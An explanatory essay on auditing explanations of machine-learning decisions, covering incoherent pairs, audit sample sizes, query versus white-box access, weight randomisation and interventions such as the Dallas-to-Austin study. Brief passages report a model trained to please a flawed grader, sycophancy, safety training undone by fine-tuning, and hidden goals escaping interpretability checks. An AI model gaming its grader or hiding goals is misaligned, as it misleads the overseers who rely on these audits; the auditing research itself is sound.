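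Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that no recipient in this position can do better. They compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. The provider is willing to give some facts about a person as reasons but wants to keep others out of its explanations, perhaps because the law forbids their use. The recipient wants to know whether the model uses any of these unwelcome facts.

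Suppose the lender doesn't want to mention postcodes. Whatever A's other facts are, the lender can find a rule that ignores postcodes and still denies A. The three remaining yes/no facts allow 8 combinations and therefore 2⁸ = 256 rules, and half of these, 128, deny someone with A's combination. One of them is absurd, because it denies only people with exactly A's debt, payment record and time at the address, but they also include "Deny anyone with high debt". A can't tell from a single denial whether the lender uses one of these 128 rules or a rule that includes the postcode. A provider can therefore give a misleading explanation that the recipient can't refute.

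Le Merrer and Trédan's proof favours the recipient by requiring an explanation to work like an "if … then" statement, so that everyone to whom the reason applies gets the same decision. A vaguer reason would be even harder to refute. Even so, A sees the statement hold only in A's own case, which any number of false generalisations would fit.

### Incoherent pairs

A second case can show that the stated reason is incomplete. If a bouncer turns someone away for wearing white shoes and then admits somebody else in white shoes, the shoes can't have been the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if the model treats them differently even though they are alike in every fact the provider is willing to give as a reason.

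A would form such a pair with someone who differs only in postcode:

| Applicant | D | L | S | P | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes | deny |
| A's counterpart | yes | no | yes | no | approve |

No rule based on debt, late payments and time at the address could produce both outputs, so the pair eliminates all 128 innocent rules. If the lender made the stronger claim that it denies everyone with high debt, A could refute it with just one approved borrower who has high debt.

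There are eight possible pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode, and in three of them the two applicants get different decisions. Not everyone can find one of these three pairs by changing the postcode on their own application. B, for example, would be denied at an unlisted postcode too, because of the debt and the late payment.

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a model has an incoherent pair if and only if its decisions depend on the unwelcome facts. Finding one pair therefore proves the dependence, but ruling it out requires trying every possible pair. Real applicants make poor pairs because two people seldom match in every other respect, and the lender may have retrained its model between their applications. A tester would usually have to invent at least one of the two applicants.

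### How many pairs a tester needs

To see how rare incoherent pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan used German Credit, a public dataset that describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features. They trained 30 small neural networks to classify customers as good or bad risks, with an average accuracy of about 77%. They chose four features that a bank would not want to give as reasons: employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner. For each network they set aside 50 customers, replaced each customer's values for these features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the output changed.

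| Feature changed | Outputs that changed | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four at once | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

Le Merrer and Trédan state that a tester would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, but these numbers actually correspond to 99.9%. If each pair has a 4.25% chance of being incoherent, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in n pairs is 0.9575ⁿ. This falls below 1% at 107 pairs and below 0.1% at 160. (The paper also appears to swap the numbers for age and employment.)

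Either way, the confidence depends on knowing the rate in advance. The rate varied widely between networks, with an average of 4.25% and a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points. If a tester finds nothing in 107 pairs, the network may ignore the four features or use them for very few people.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user could hardly detect the problem. This seems right, since an applicant can't send a bank a hundred pairs of invented loan applications, and a provider can limit how many queries it accepts. But a regulator with query access could run 2,555 pairs through a small network in moments. To help A, the regulator would need only one query, using A's own application with a different postcode, rather than a random search.

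Heavy reliance on a forbidden fact is also easier to find than light reliance. Suppose the model approves a share p of one group and approves a second, otherwise identical group at α times that rate. Suppose also that anyone it approves as a member of the second group would also be approved as a member of the first. Then, by Le Merrer and Trédan's formulas, a share p(1 − α) of pairs will be incoherent. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat a ratio α below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.8, 10% of pairs are incoherent, and testing 44 pairs gives 99% confidence of finding at least one that is.

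### Pooling many decisions and explanations

A consumer group could collect and compare the decisions and notices of many applicants. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many applicants it would need. Their auditor receives the model's output and the provider's explanation for each person in a random sample, and can't choose who is in the sample.

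A local explanation can be defined as a region together with a simple rule. The region is a set of possible inputs that includes the person concerned, and the rule is supposed to match the model throughout the region. An anchor, for example, marks out a region and states that the model gives nearly everyone in it the same answer. "High debt" is an anchor if it means that the model denies nearly everyone with high debt.

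The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the simple rule and the model disagree. Here are four explanations that A might receive, again with the 16 kinds of applicant equally common:

| Region | Simple rule | Share of applicants in the region | Local loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | deny | 8/16 | 3/8 |
| Listed postcode and short time at the address | deny | 4/16 | 0 |
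| No late payment | deny if P and S, otherwise approve | 8/16 | 0 |
| Exactly A's four facts | deny | 1/16 | 0 |

The last row shows why a low local loss is not enough. An explanation that covers only people identical to A can't be wrong, but A learns nothing from it beyond the decision. The absurd rule in Le Merrer and Trédan's proof has much the same defect.

To judge a provider's explanations as a whole, the auditor picks an acceptable level of local loss, such as 10%, and asks what share of people receive explanations with at least that much loss. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this share the explainability loss. They prefer it to an average, which would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. If the lender gave "high debt" to A and a true explanation to every other kind of applicant, its explainability loss would be 1/16.

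The locality of the explanations is the share of the population in the smallest region any of them uses. Slightly confusingly, a small number means that the explanations are very local. The loan model allows true explanations with a locality of 1/4. Everyone it denies has both facts from at least one of the two pairs, and everyone it approves lacks at least one fact from each pair. Two facts are therefore enough to explain any decision, and a quarter of all applicants share any two facts.

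### Why small regions are hard to audit

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases an auditor needs depends mainly on locality. Let λ be the locality, γ the acceptable local loss, ε₁ the error allowed in applying that threshold, ε₂ the error allowed in the reported share, and ε the larger of the two errors. With c₀ and c₁ as constants and logarithmic factors left out, the bounds on the number of cases n are

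too few: n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

enough: n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Both grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a thousand times smaller require about a thousand times as many cases.

A straightforward procedure gives the upper bound. The auditor splits the cases into two groups. For each explanation in one group, the auditor finds the people in the other group who fall within its region and counts how often the simple rule gets their outcome wrong. If judging an explanation takes 100 people in its region, the auditor needs about 400 cases when the region covers a quarter of the population and about 100 million when it covers one person in a million.

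The lower bound is harder to prove, because an auditor with too few people in each region might still combine weak evidence from many regions. Suppose the acceptable local loss is 25%. One lender's explanations are each wrong for 20% of the people they cover, so all are acceptable. Half of another lender's explanations are wrong for 10% and half for 30%, so half are unacceptable. An auditor who sees only one other person in each region will find that 20% of the checks fail for both lenders.

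Checking two people per region would help, because both checks would fail in 4% of the first lender's regions and 5% of the second's. The proof therefore constructs examples that also agree on pairs, triples and larger groups, up to a size that grows with the precision the auditor wants. With too few cases, the auditor's estimate is then wrong at least a third of the time. This is a worst-case result, meaning that every auditing method fails for some model and set of explanations, even if the explanations are plain anchors. Other models may be much easier to audit.

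Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an example in which accurate explanations must be extremely local. The data lie on three closely spaced nested spheres, and a point is equally likely to be on any of them. The model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball around a point and a flat cut that separates the two answers within the ball. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat cut to separate the answers, and a ball small enough for the spheres to look flat contains hardly any of the data.

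For a point on the outer sphere, an explanation with a local loss below 1/6 covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features.

| Features (d) | Largest share an accurate explanation can cover | Cases needed to expect 100 in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 9 | 900 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | about 2 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | about 116 billion |

With 20 features, the auditor would need more than ten times as many cases as there are people alive. But real lending data may not resemble three spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of image classifiers are about as local in practice, because they pick out particular pixels in a particular picture. They argue this from published examples and didn't measure it.

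They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that a model deserves trust, and that an auditor needs more access to it. This is too sweeping for simple cases, as they partly acknowledge. The method for generating anchors tries to make each region as large as possible, and they accept that people can audit anchors for tables of data with few features. Their lower bound also does not apply to data that consist only of separate points, such as the 16 kinds of loan applicant. In that example, no region can cover less than 1/16 of the population, so about 1,600 random cases would include 100 of each kind.

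### Shared regions and unknown populations

Later work confirms that the size of the regions matters and finds that their overlap does too. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) studied how many cases it takes to estimate the average outcome among the people in each person's region. An auditor checking anchors faces this problem, because the average shows how often the stated answer is right.

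The number of cases an audit needs depends on how many people one can pick without any of them being in another's region. If everyone's region is the whole population, that number is one, and a small sample is enough however complicated the model is. With thousands of separate regions, an audit needs far more cases, at least if many of the regions contain people with different outcomes. A lender that gave large groups the same few reasons would therefore be easier to audit than one that tailored each notice to a single customer, though customers might prefer the tailored notice.

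Bressan and colleagues also found that even someone who knows the model exactly may be unable to make the estimate. The average depends on who is in the region as well as on how the model treats them. If a lender tells A that it refuses 90% of applicants with high debt, reading the lender's code won't show whether that is true. The assessor also needs to know how many of those applicants have a late payment or have recently moved to a listed postcode.

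### What a true explanation reveals about other cases

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theorem does not apply to SHAP, because a list of attributions does not specify a region or a rule for the people in it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cover SHAP in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, but they assume that the explanation is correct and ask what the recipient can infer from it about the model's other answers.

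Before receiving an explanation, the recipient knows only that the model is one of those that would have produced this decision. The explanation rules out the models that don't fit it. Günther and colleagues call it informative if this also rules out some pattern of answers for a random sample of other people. By this standard, SHAP attributions are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions, and a deep enough tree can treat tiny groups of people differently. A SHAP attribution depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the person being explained to. A deep tree can therefore produce the right SHAP values for that person and still give any combination of answers to a finite sample of other people.

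Similar arguments apply to gradients, anchors that allow exceptions and ordinary counterfactuals when the model may be arbitrarily complicated. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, since the result holds for any finite number of them (provided that the anchors don't overlap). All of these methods become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, but what counts as simple depends on the method. For SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals, a decision tree that applies at most three tests to any input is simple enough. Gradients are uninformative about such a tree because its output changes in jumps. They become informative if the model's output changes smoothly and its gradient can't vary too quickly. An applicant would usually have to rely on the lender's assurance that the model meets any of these conditions.

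"Uninformative" overstates some of these results. Günther and colleagues consider only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, and leave probable conclusions to future work. They also assume continuous data, in which no two people have exactly the same income. A counterfactual then reveals the output for one possible input that no one else is likely to match, which may be all the recipient wants. An applicant who learns that a lender would have accepted them at £45,000 knows something useful about their own case, although the theorem implies that they can't be certain of the same answer at £46,000 or when they are a year older.

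Two kinds of explanation are informative even about complicated models. An anchor without exceptions gives the model's answer for a whole region. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one shows that no smaller change would have altered the decision. Günther and colleagues point out that, in practice, the programs that search for counterfactuals don't guarantee that the one they find is the nearest.

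### What changes when the auditor can choose the inputs

An auditor with query access can invent an applicant like A's counterpart, whereas a consumer group that collects notices has to wait for one to apply. With sixteen queries, the auditor can settle every behavioural claim about the loan model, but not claims about its mechanism. A model with 30 yes/no facts would need 2³⁰ queries (about 1.07 billion). That is far too many to send to a bank's website, but an auditor who could run the model a thousand times a second would finish in under two weeks. With 40 facts, the same check would take about 35 years at that speed.

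Most claims don't require a complete check. The numbers below are for a model with four yes/no facts and one with 30, and they show how many queries it takes to prove a claim with certainty:

| Claim | 4 facts | 30 facts |
|---|---|---|
| "A would have been approved at an unlisted postcode" | 1 | 1 |
| "Apart from the postcode and time at the address, no single change would have been enough for A" | 2 | 28 |
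| "Anyone with a listed postcode and a short time at the address gets a denial" | 4 | about 268 million |
| "The model never uses the postcode" | 16 | about 1.07 billion |

Refuting a false claim can be much quicker. Submitting A's application and a copy with a different postcode disproves the last claim in two queries. Adding features increases the number of queries needed to check a general claim, but not a claim about one person and one change.

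In *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, Li (2026) exhaustively examined small models, using simplified credit, income and medical data with 6 to 12 yes/no facts, to find the smallest set of facts that settles a decision whatever else comes to light. For A, this set is the listed postcode and the short time at the address. In Li's models, it contained two to four facts. Li started from a full description of each model, but an outsider could get the same information about a model with 12 yes/no facts by querying all 4,096 combinations. Li also proved that finding the smallest set is extremely hard in the worst case.

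When a complete check is impossible, the auditor can sample. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes how to do this for anchors. The auditor invents applicants who fall in the anchor's region, queries the model on each, and counts how many get the stated answer. By a standard inequality, 738 queries are enough to estimate the true share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Unlike Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's bounds, this number doesn't grow as the region shrinks, because every query falls inside it. But the invented applicants have to resemble the real ones in that region, and if it covers only one person in a million, the auditor may not know what the real ones are like.

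An auditor who suspects the provider of lying may do better to ignore the anchors. If changing the postcode alters at least 5% of decisions, testing 59 random pairs will reveal this with 95% confidence, which takes far fewer queries than checking one anchor to within 5 points. Yadav and colleagues make this comparison in general terms, and it supports Bordt and colleagues' advice that examiners test the decisions directly.

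Truthful explanations can save an auditor many queries, though. Suppose the auditor knows that the model adds up weighted features and refuses anyone below a threshold. The nearest counterfactual then changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it does not change a feature with zero weight. One query answered with the nearest counterfactual is therefore enough to show whether the model uses a given feature.

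Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees whose explanation for each answer was the list of questions that led to it. For a tree with 1,030 nodes, trained on credit card data, their auditor needed an average of 54 queries to discover that the model used the customer's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. These savings depend on the explanations being honest and on the auditor knowing the type of model.

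### Claims that one run of the model can settle

Checking a counterfactual takes one query if the claim is only that a certain change would reverse the decision. Checking that no smaller change would do so is much harder, and Yadav and colleagues note that for some types of model it can be computationally intractable. They suggest sampling inputs closer to the original and seeing whether any of them reverses the decision, which can refute the claim that no smaller change would work but can't prove it.

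In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a system around claims that are easy to check. They call a claim directly verifiable if one can specify an input and run the model on it to determine whether the claim is true. "With this change, the model chooses that action" is directly verifiable, but "debt contributed +0.07" is not, because the number is calculated from many runs.

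In one system, a language model drafted an explanation of another model's decision, broke the draft into separate claims and tested the doubtful ones. The main experiment used models trained to play an open-world computer game. If a draft claimed that a model had made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, the system could remove the iron from the scene and run that model again. The system dropped or rewrote claims that failed and didn't present untested ones as fact.

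Kim and colleagues scored an explanation by having another language model use it to write five predictions of what the player would do in altered scenes, then running the player to see how many were right.

| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft without testing | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Draft that the language model reconsidered without running the player | 0.18 | 0.96 |
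| Draft with claims tested on the player | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Reconsidering the draft hardly helped, as one would expect if persuasiveness is no evidence of soundness. Fluency was nearly perfect throughout, but even after testing, more than half of the predictions were wrong. A prediction can also fail because the second language model misread the explanation or misjudged what followed from it, so the share of wrong predictions is not the share of false statements.

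The results were less impressive for tables of data such as German Credit. A language model that never queried the model it was explaining scored 0.74, while the system that tested its claims scored 0.70. The datasets are well known, so a language model can guess from general knowledge that the size of a loan matters, for example. Kim and colleagues then removed each model's most important feature and retrained it. The guesses got worse, while the tested explanations scored 0.71. When a model behaves sensibly, a good score for predicting its behaviour doesn't show that the explanation describes that particular model.

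Kim and colleagues also point out that a confirmed counterfactual does not establish a unique cause or a general rule. One query would confirm either of A's two true counterfactuals, but A would not learn from either how the lender treats other people. A lender that limited its notices to such claims would say less about its model than one that sent a table of attributions, but an outsider could check every claim.

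### Whether the right model is answering

Queries provide evidence only about the model that answers them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that if all the answers and explanations come from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this. They suggest that the provider could give its model to a trusted third party, which would answer the auditor's queries. An auditor who already holds some past decisions can partly check for a different model by resubmitting those applications and comparing the results. If A was rejected but the model now approves the same application, the lender needs to explain the difference, although it may only have retrained its model since A applied.

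## What access to the model's internals adds

An assessor who has the lender's program can read that it refused A because of the postcode and the short time at the address, without making sixteen queries. They can also tell this program from the other lender's, which gives the same sixteen answers by different steps. No number of queries could distinguish the two. A neural network has no such rule to read, but an assessor with access to its internals can still run tests that an outsider can't.

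### Kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) classify audits by what the auditor can see. Black-box access is query access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output or some of the network's activations (the intermediate values it calculates for a particular input). White-box access gives the auditor all the weights and activations and the ability to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers the records around a model, including its training data, source code, documentation and the developer's test results. An auditor may have the weights without the records, or the reverse.

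| Access | What the assessor can do | A claim this makes testable |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Choose inputs and see the decisions | "The model would have approved A at an unlisted postcode" |
| Partial outputs | See the score behind each decision | "One fewer credit inquiry would have lowered the predicted risk" |
| Weights and activations | Read, change and retrain the model | "The model tests the postcode and the time at the address as a pair" |
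| Training data and documentation | Trace the model's behaviour to its origins | "The model learned to penalise the postcode from past clerks' decisions" |

An assessor can learn more from a model's scores than from its decisions alone. If an applicant is far above the refusal threshold, no single change alters the decision, so an assessor who sees only decisions learns little from trying changes one at a time. The scores show how much each change mattered. An assessor would also need scores to check the shares in Nair and colleagues' procedure, because those shares divide up a difference between two scores.

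White-box access lets an assessor study the parts of a system separately. Casper and colleagues point out that an outsider can't separate a model from the filters on its inputs and outputs. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in certain postcodes before its model processes their applications. If the lender told these applicants that the model had rejected them because of their finances, the explanation would be false, but the system's output would look the same whether the filter or the model had refused them.

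Retraining can test claims about what a model cannot do. Casper and colleagues report that retraining on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. A model that is said to be unable to do something may therefore only have learned to refuse.

Casper and colleagues also argue that explanations based on queries alone are often unreliable, partly because they fail to identify which inputs cause which outputs. This is a fair criticism of many methods that summarise queries, but it does not apply to a claim that a single query can settle.

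Their case is stronger for claims that a model does not do something. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' views. An auditor with query access can only collect conversations in which the model treats conservatives and liberals alike. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. This isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed. Success wouldn't prove sycophancy either, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use.

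Developers worry that auditors with this much access will leak the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. The interface needs careful design, because some harmless-looking results, such as the products of weights and activations, might let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

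### Scrambling the weights

One of the simplest tests that require access to the weights checks whether an explanation depends on them. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. The tester produces an explanation for one input, replaces the model's weights with random numbers, then repeats the process for the same input and compares the two explanations. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have been about what the model learned in training, because randomising the weights destroys that.

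The loan model has no weights to randomise, but a tester can shuffle which facts it pairs. One shuffle gives this rule:

deny = (D and P) or (L and S)

This model also refuses A, but because of the high debt and the listed postcode. SHAP's figures change accordingly, to +0.32 each for D and P, +0.07 for S and −0.14 for L. Under the real rule, P and S had the two large shares. A lender that writes "high debt" on every notice fails the test because its explanation for A stays the same, even though that explanation happens to be true of the shuffled model. One shuffle may not be enough, since four facts can be paired in only three ways, and one of those is the original rule.

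An explanation can pass the test and still be unsound. Suppose the lender's software always names the fact with the smallest SHAP share, ignoring sign. For A it gives "high debt" under the real rule and "short time at the address" under the shuffled one. The explanation changes when the model changes, as the test requires, but it is wrong both times.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that feature attribution and several methods that examine a network's internals can also produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. It had tested a great many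 spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance. The paper recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

### Changing an internal state

In an intervention, the assessor changes something inside the model and sees whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The two lenders with identical answers make a simple example. The first lender's program denies credit if either of two tests is positive (D and L, or P and S). The second lender's program denies credit if all four of its tests are positive (D or P, D or S, L or P, L or S). An assessor with access to the running programs can force the result of a test to "no" and leave everything else alone:

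| Program | Result forced to "no" | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | D and L | deny | deny |
| First lender | P and S | approve | deny |
| First lender | both of these | approve | approve |
| Second lender | any one of its four tests | approve | approve |

The explanation "A's denial came from the test of P and S" correctly predicts the first two results for A. The same interventions distinguish the two programs.

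B's results show that a part of a model can matter even when switching it off changes nothing. Both of B's tests were positive, and either was enough for a denial, so forcing "P and S" to "no" leaves the denial in place. An assessor who switched off one test at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered to B.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In a language model, the assessor first has to find the internal state to change. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked it to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training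 data.

To find out, the researchers used a more readable substitute that they had trained to imitate parts of Claude. It contains 30 million features, which here means internal parts that are active only on certain inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it, then traced which features influenced which. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" led to "Austin".

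This was still a hypothesis about Claude, based on the substitute. The researchers settled the labels and groups first, so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results, and then intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

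In the most telling test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised "Austin" as the answer to this sentence, the swap should not have produced California's capital.

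The diagram also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. The explanation that the model worked out the state and then its capital is therefore sound but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes for almost every prompt they investigated.

### What a successful intervention proves

An intervention can change the output without identifying the main cause. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to please a flawed automated grader. The grader's supposed biases included favouring recipes with chocolate. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features that represented the grader's biases changed the answer to "vegetables", but the diagram showed that these features had contributed only weakly. Features for recipes in general had contributed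 more, because training had also directly taught the model to suggest chocolate. An explanation that named the grader's biases as the main reason would therefore have passed the intervention test despite being wrong.

The change can also be unnatural. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value, and some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others, mostly when the replacement for Texas wasn't a US state. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, recount a dispute over whether interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Defenders of one such method replied in part that its explanations can still be used to predict and control what the model does. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour, but an assessor has to judge what the model did without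 intervention.

Some effects inside a model seem to confirm an explanation when the test itself guarantees them. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their technique produces some effects of this kind whether or not the proposed mechanism is right. They therefore put most weight on changes in the final output, which the technique doesn't guarantee.

### Reading a substitute model

The Dallas diagram describes the substitute, so it is accurate for Claude only to the extent that the two work alike. Šekrst and Geld argue that the intervention reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The answer "Sacramento" came from Claude, so a badly wrong diagram would probably have led to failed predictions. But the "Texas" features that the researchers changed still belonged to the substitute. Olah and others also found substitutes that matched the original's outputs but used mechanisms the original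 didn't have.

This substitute also doesn't explain attention, the part of the network that moves information between words. It copies the original's attention patterns for each prompt. Where its calculations differ from Claude's, the researchers add a correction that nobody can interpret. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

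Researchers turned to substitutes because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. Some now argue that the substitute is unnecessary. Cammarata attributes much of this problem to weak tools and faults in older networks, and favours studying the network directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise find that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

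An assessor who reads the original model's own neurons doesn't have to worry about imitation, but can still label the neurons wrongly. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in an open language model that adds "John" to the output in response to two unrelated prompts. One concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. An assessor who relied on the description would know when the neuron was active but not what it did. Shone and Dunlap test their own readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

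### Several mechanisms that fit the same evidence

Even with full access to a tiny network and unlimited interventions, more than one explanation may remain. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It calculates XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of the inputs is "yes". One way to calculate this is "at least one, and not both". Another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Like the two lenders' programs, the two methods always give the same answer.

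The researchers looked for the network's method in two ways. First, they listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 gave perfect answers. The researchers then assigned logical operations to the neurons in each circuit and found that, on average, about 536 assignments per circuit matched the neurons' activity.

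The other search began with two candidate algorithms. For each one, the researchers looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps, meaning that changing those neurons affected the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the circuit search and from 8 to about 3,700 with the algorithm search. The circuit search never found exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. The researchers accept that language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale has to show why.

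The counts from the circuit search overstate the problem. That search finds circuits that are enough on their own to produce the answers, just as debt and a late payment are enough for B's denial. Several circuits can be enough at once, and the complete network may use all of them. The algorithm search is stronger evidence of the problem, because an assessor who had tried only one of the two algorithms would have seen it pass every test and might have reported it as the mechanism.

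An intervention therefore supports an explanation mainly by ruling out rival explanations. The California swap counts against pure memorisation, but other mechanisms in which the state matters could also have produced "Sacramento". The assessor can still accept what all the surviving explanations have in common. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the purpose is to predict or control a model. When a unique explanation is necessary, they propose stricter tests that would require it to account for all the internal states and to justify leaving any component out.

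### Having the weights without understanding them

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers design the training process but in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms that result. This can be true even of very small models. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, describes models that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple tasks. One of them, with 432 weights, takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. By January 2026, the centre's researchers had put substantial effort into this model but hadn't fully understood it. The largest model they believed they more or less understood had 32 weights.

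They set a demanding standard for understanding a model. An explanation has to estimate the model's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, without running it on examples. The explanation is complete if it leaves the accuracy hardly more surprising than one would expect from the amount of training. A more modest goal is to estimate the accuracy as precisely as one could by testing the model on random examples for the same computing time. Hilton writes that even this would be a major research breakthrough for the 432-weight model. So researchers who had every weight could still learn more about the model's accuracy by querying it.

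AI systems have since become surprisingly good at reading weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a network that played a computer game. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It also diagnosed a fault that made a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, repeat itself in loops, and fixed the fault by editing 0.016% of that model's weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

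Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, replies that a skilled person could have done the same. The game network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and three lines of code are enough to show which parts of the screen its first layer responds to. Whether the reader is superhuman hardly matters to an assessor, because either way people or machines can recover some facts from weights that look like meaningless numbers. The repair is the more useful result because it was also an intervention. The diagnosis implied that a particular edit would stop the loops, and the model improved when Astra made it. Recognising Breakout is a much more modest result, since it explains none of the network's individual moves.

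The laboratories have lowered their ambitions for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals during 2025. Lindsey, at Anthropic, reported in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text were more tractable, and the company was already using monitors based on them, but the team didn't consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. The team also had a new reason to look inside models, because the latest ones can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

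An assessor can still test many claims without understanding the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude used an internal representation of Texas without knowing what most of the rest of the model did. But a claim that something is absent, such as "the model has no hidden goal", can be false because of a part nobody has examined. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a problem using their methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

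### Models simple enough to read

A lender can avoid most of these difficulties by using a model that people can read. With the four-fact rule, the assessor doesn't need a substitute or have to rule out rival mechanisms, because the program's steps are readable. They can check any explanation of a decision against the rule, including claims that a fact plays no part. They can also work out the effect of a change before anyone makes it. A lending manager or a lawyer could do this without training in machine learning, so the lender could choose from many more assessors.

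A model's readability depends on its size as well as its type. Yadav and colleagues tested a decision tree with 1,030 nodes. Anyone can follow the questions that led to one customer's result, but most people would need a computer to search the tree to learn how it treats customers in general. The inputs have to be understandable too. A two-line rule is not much help if one of its inputs is a risk score that the lender bought from another company.

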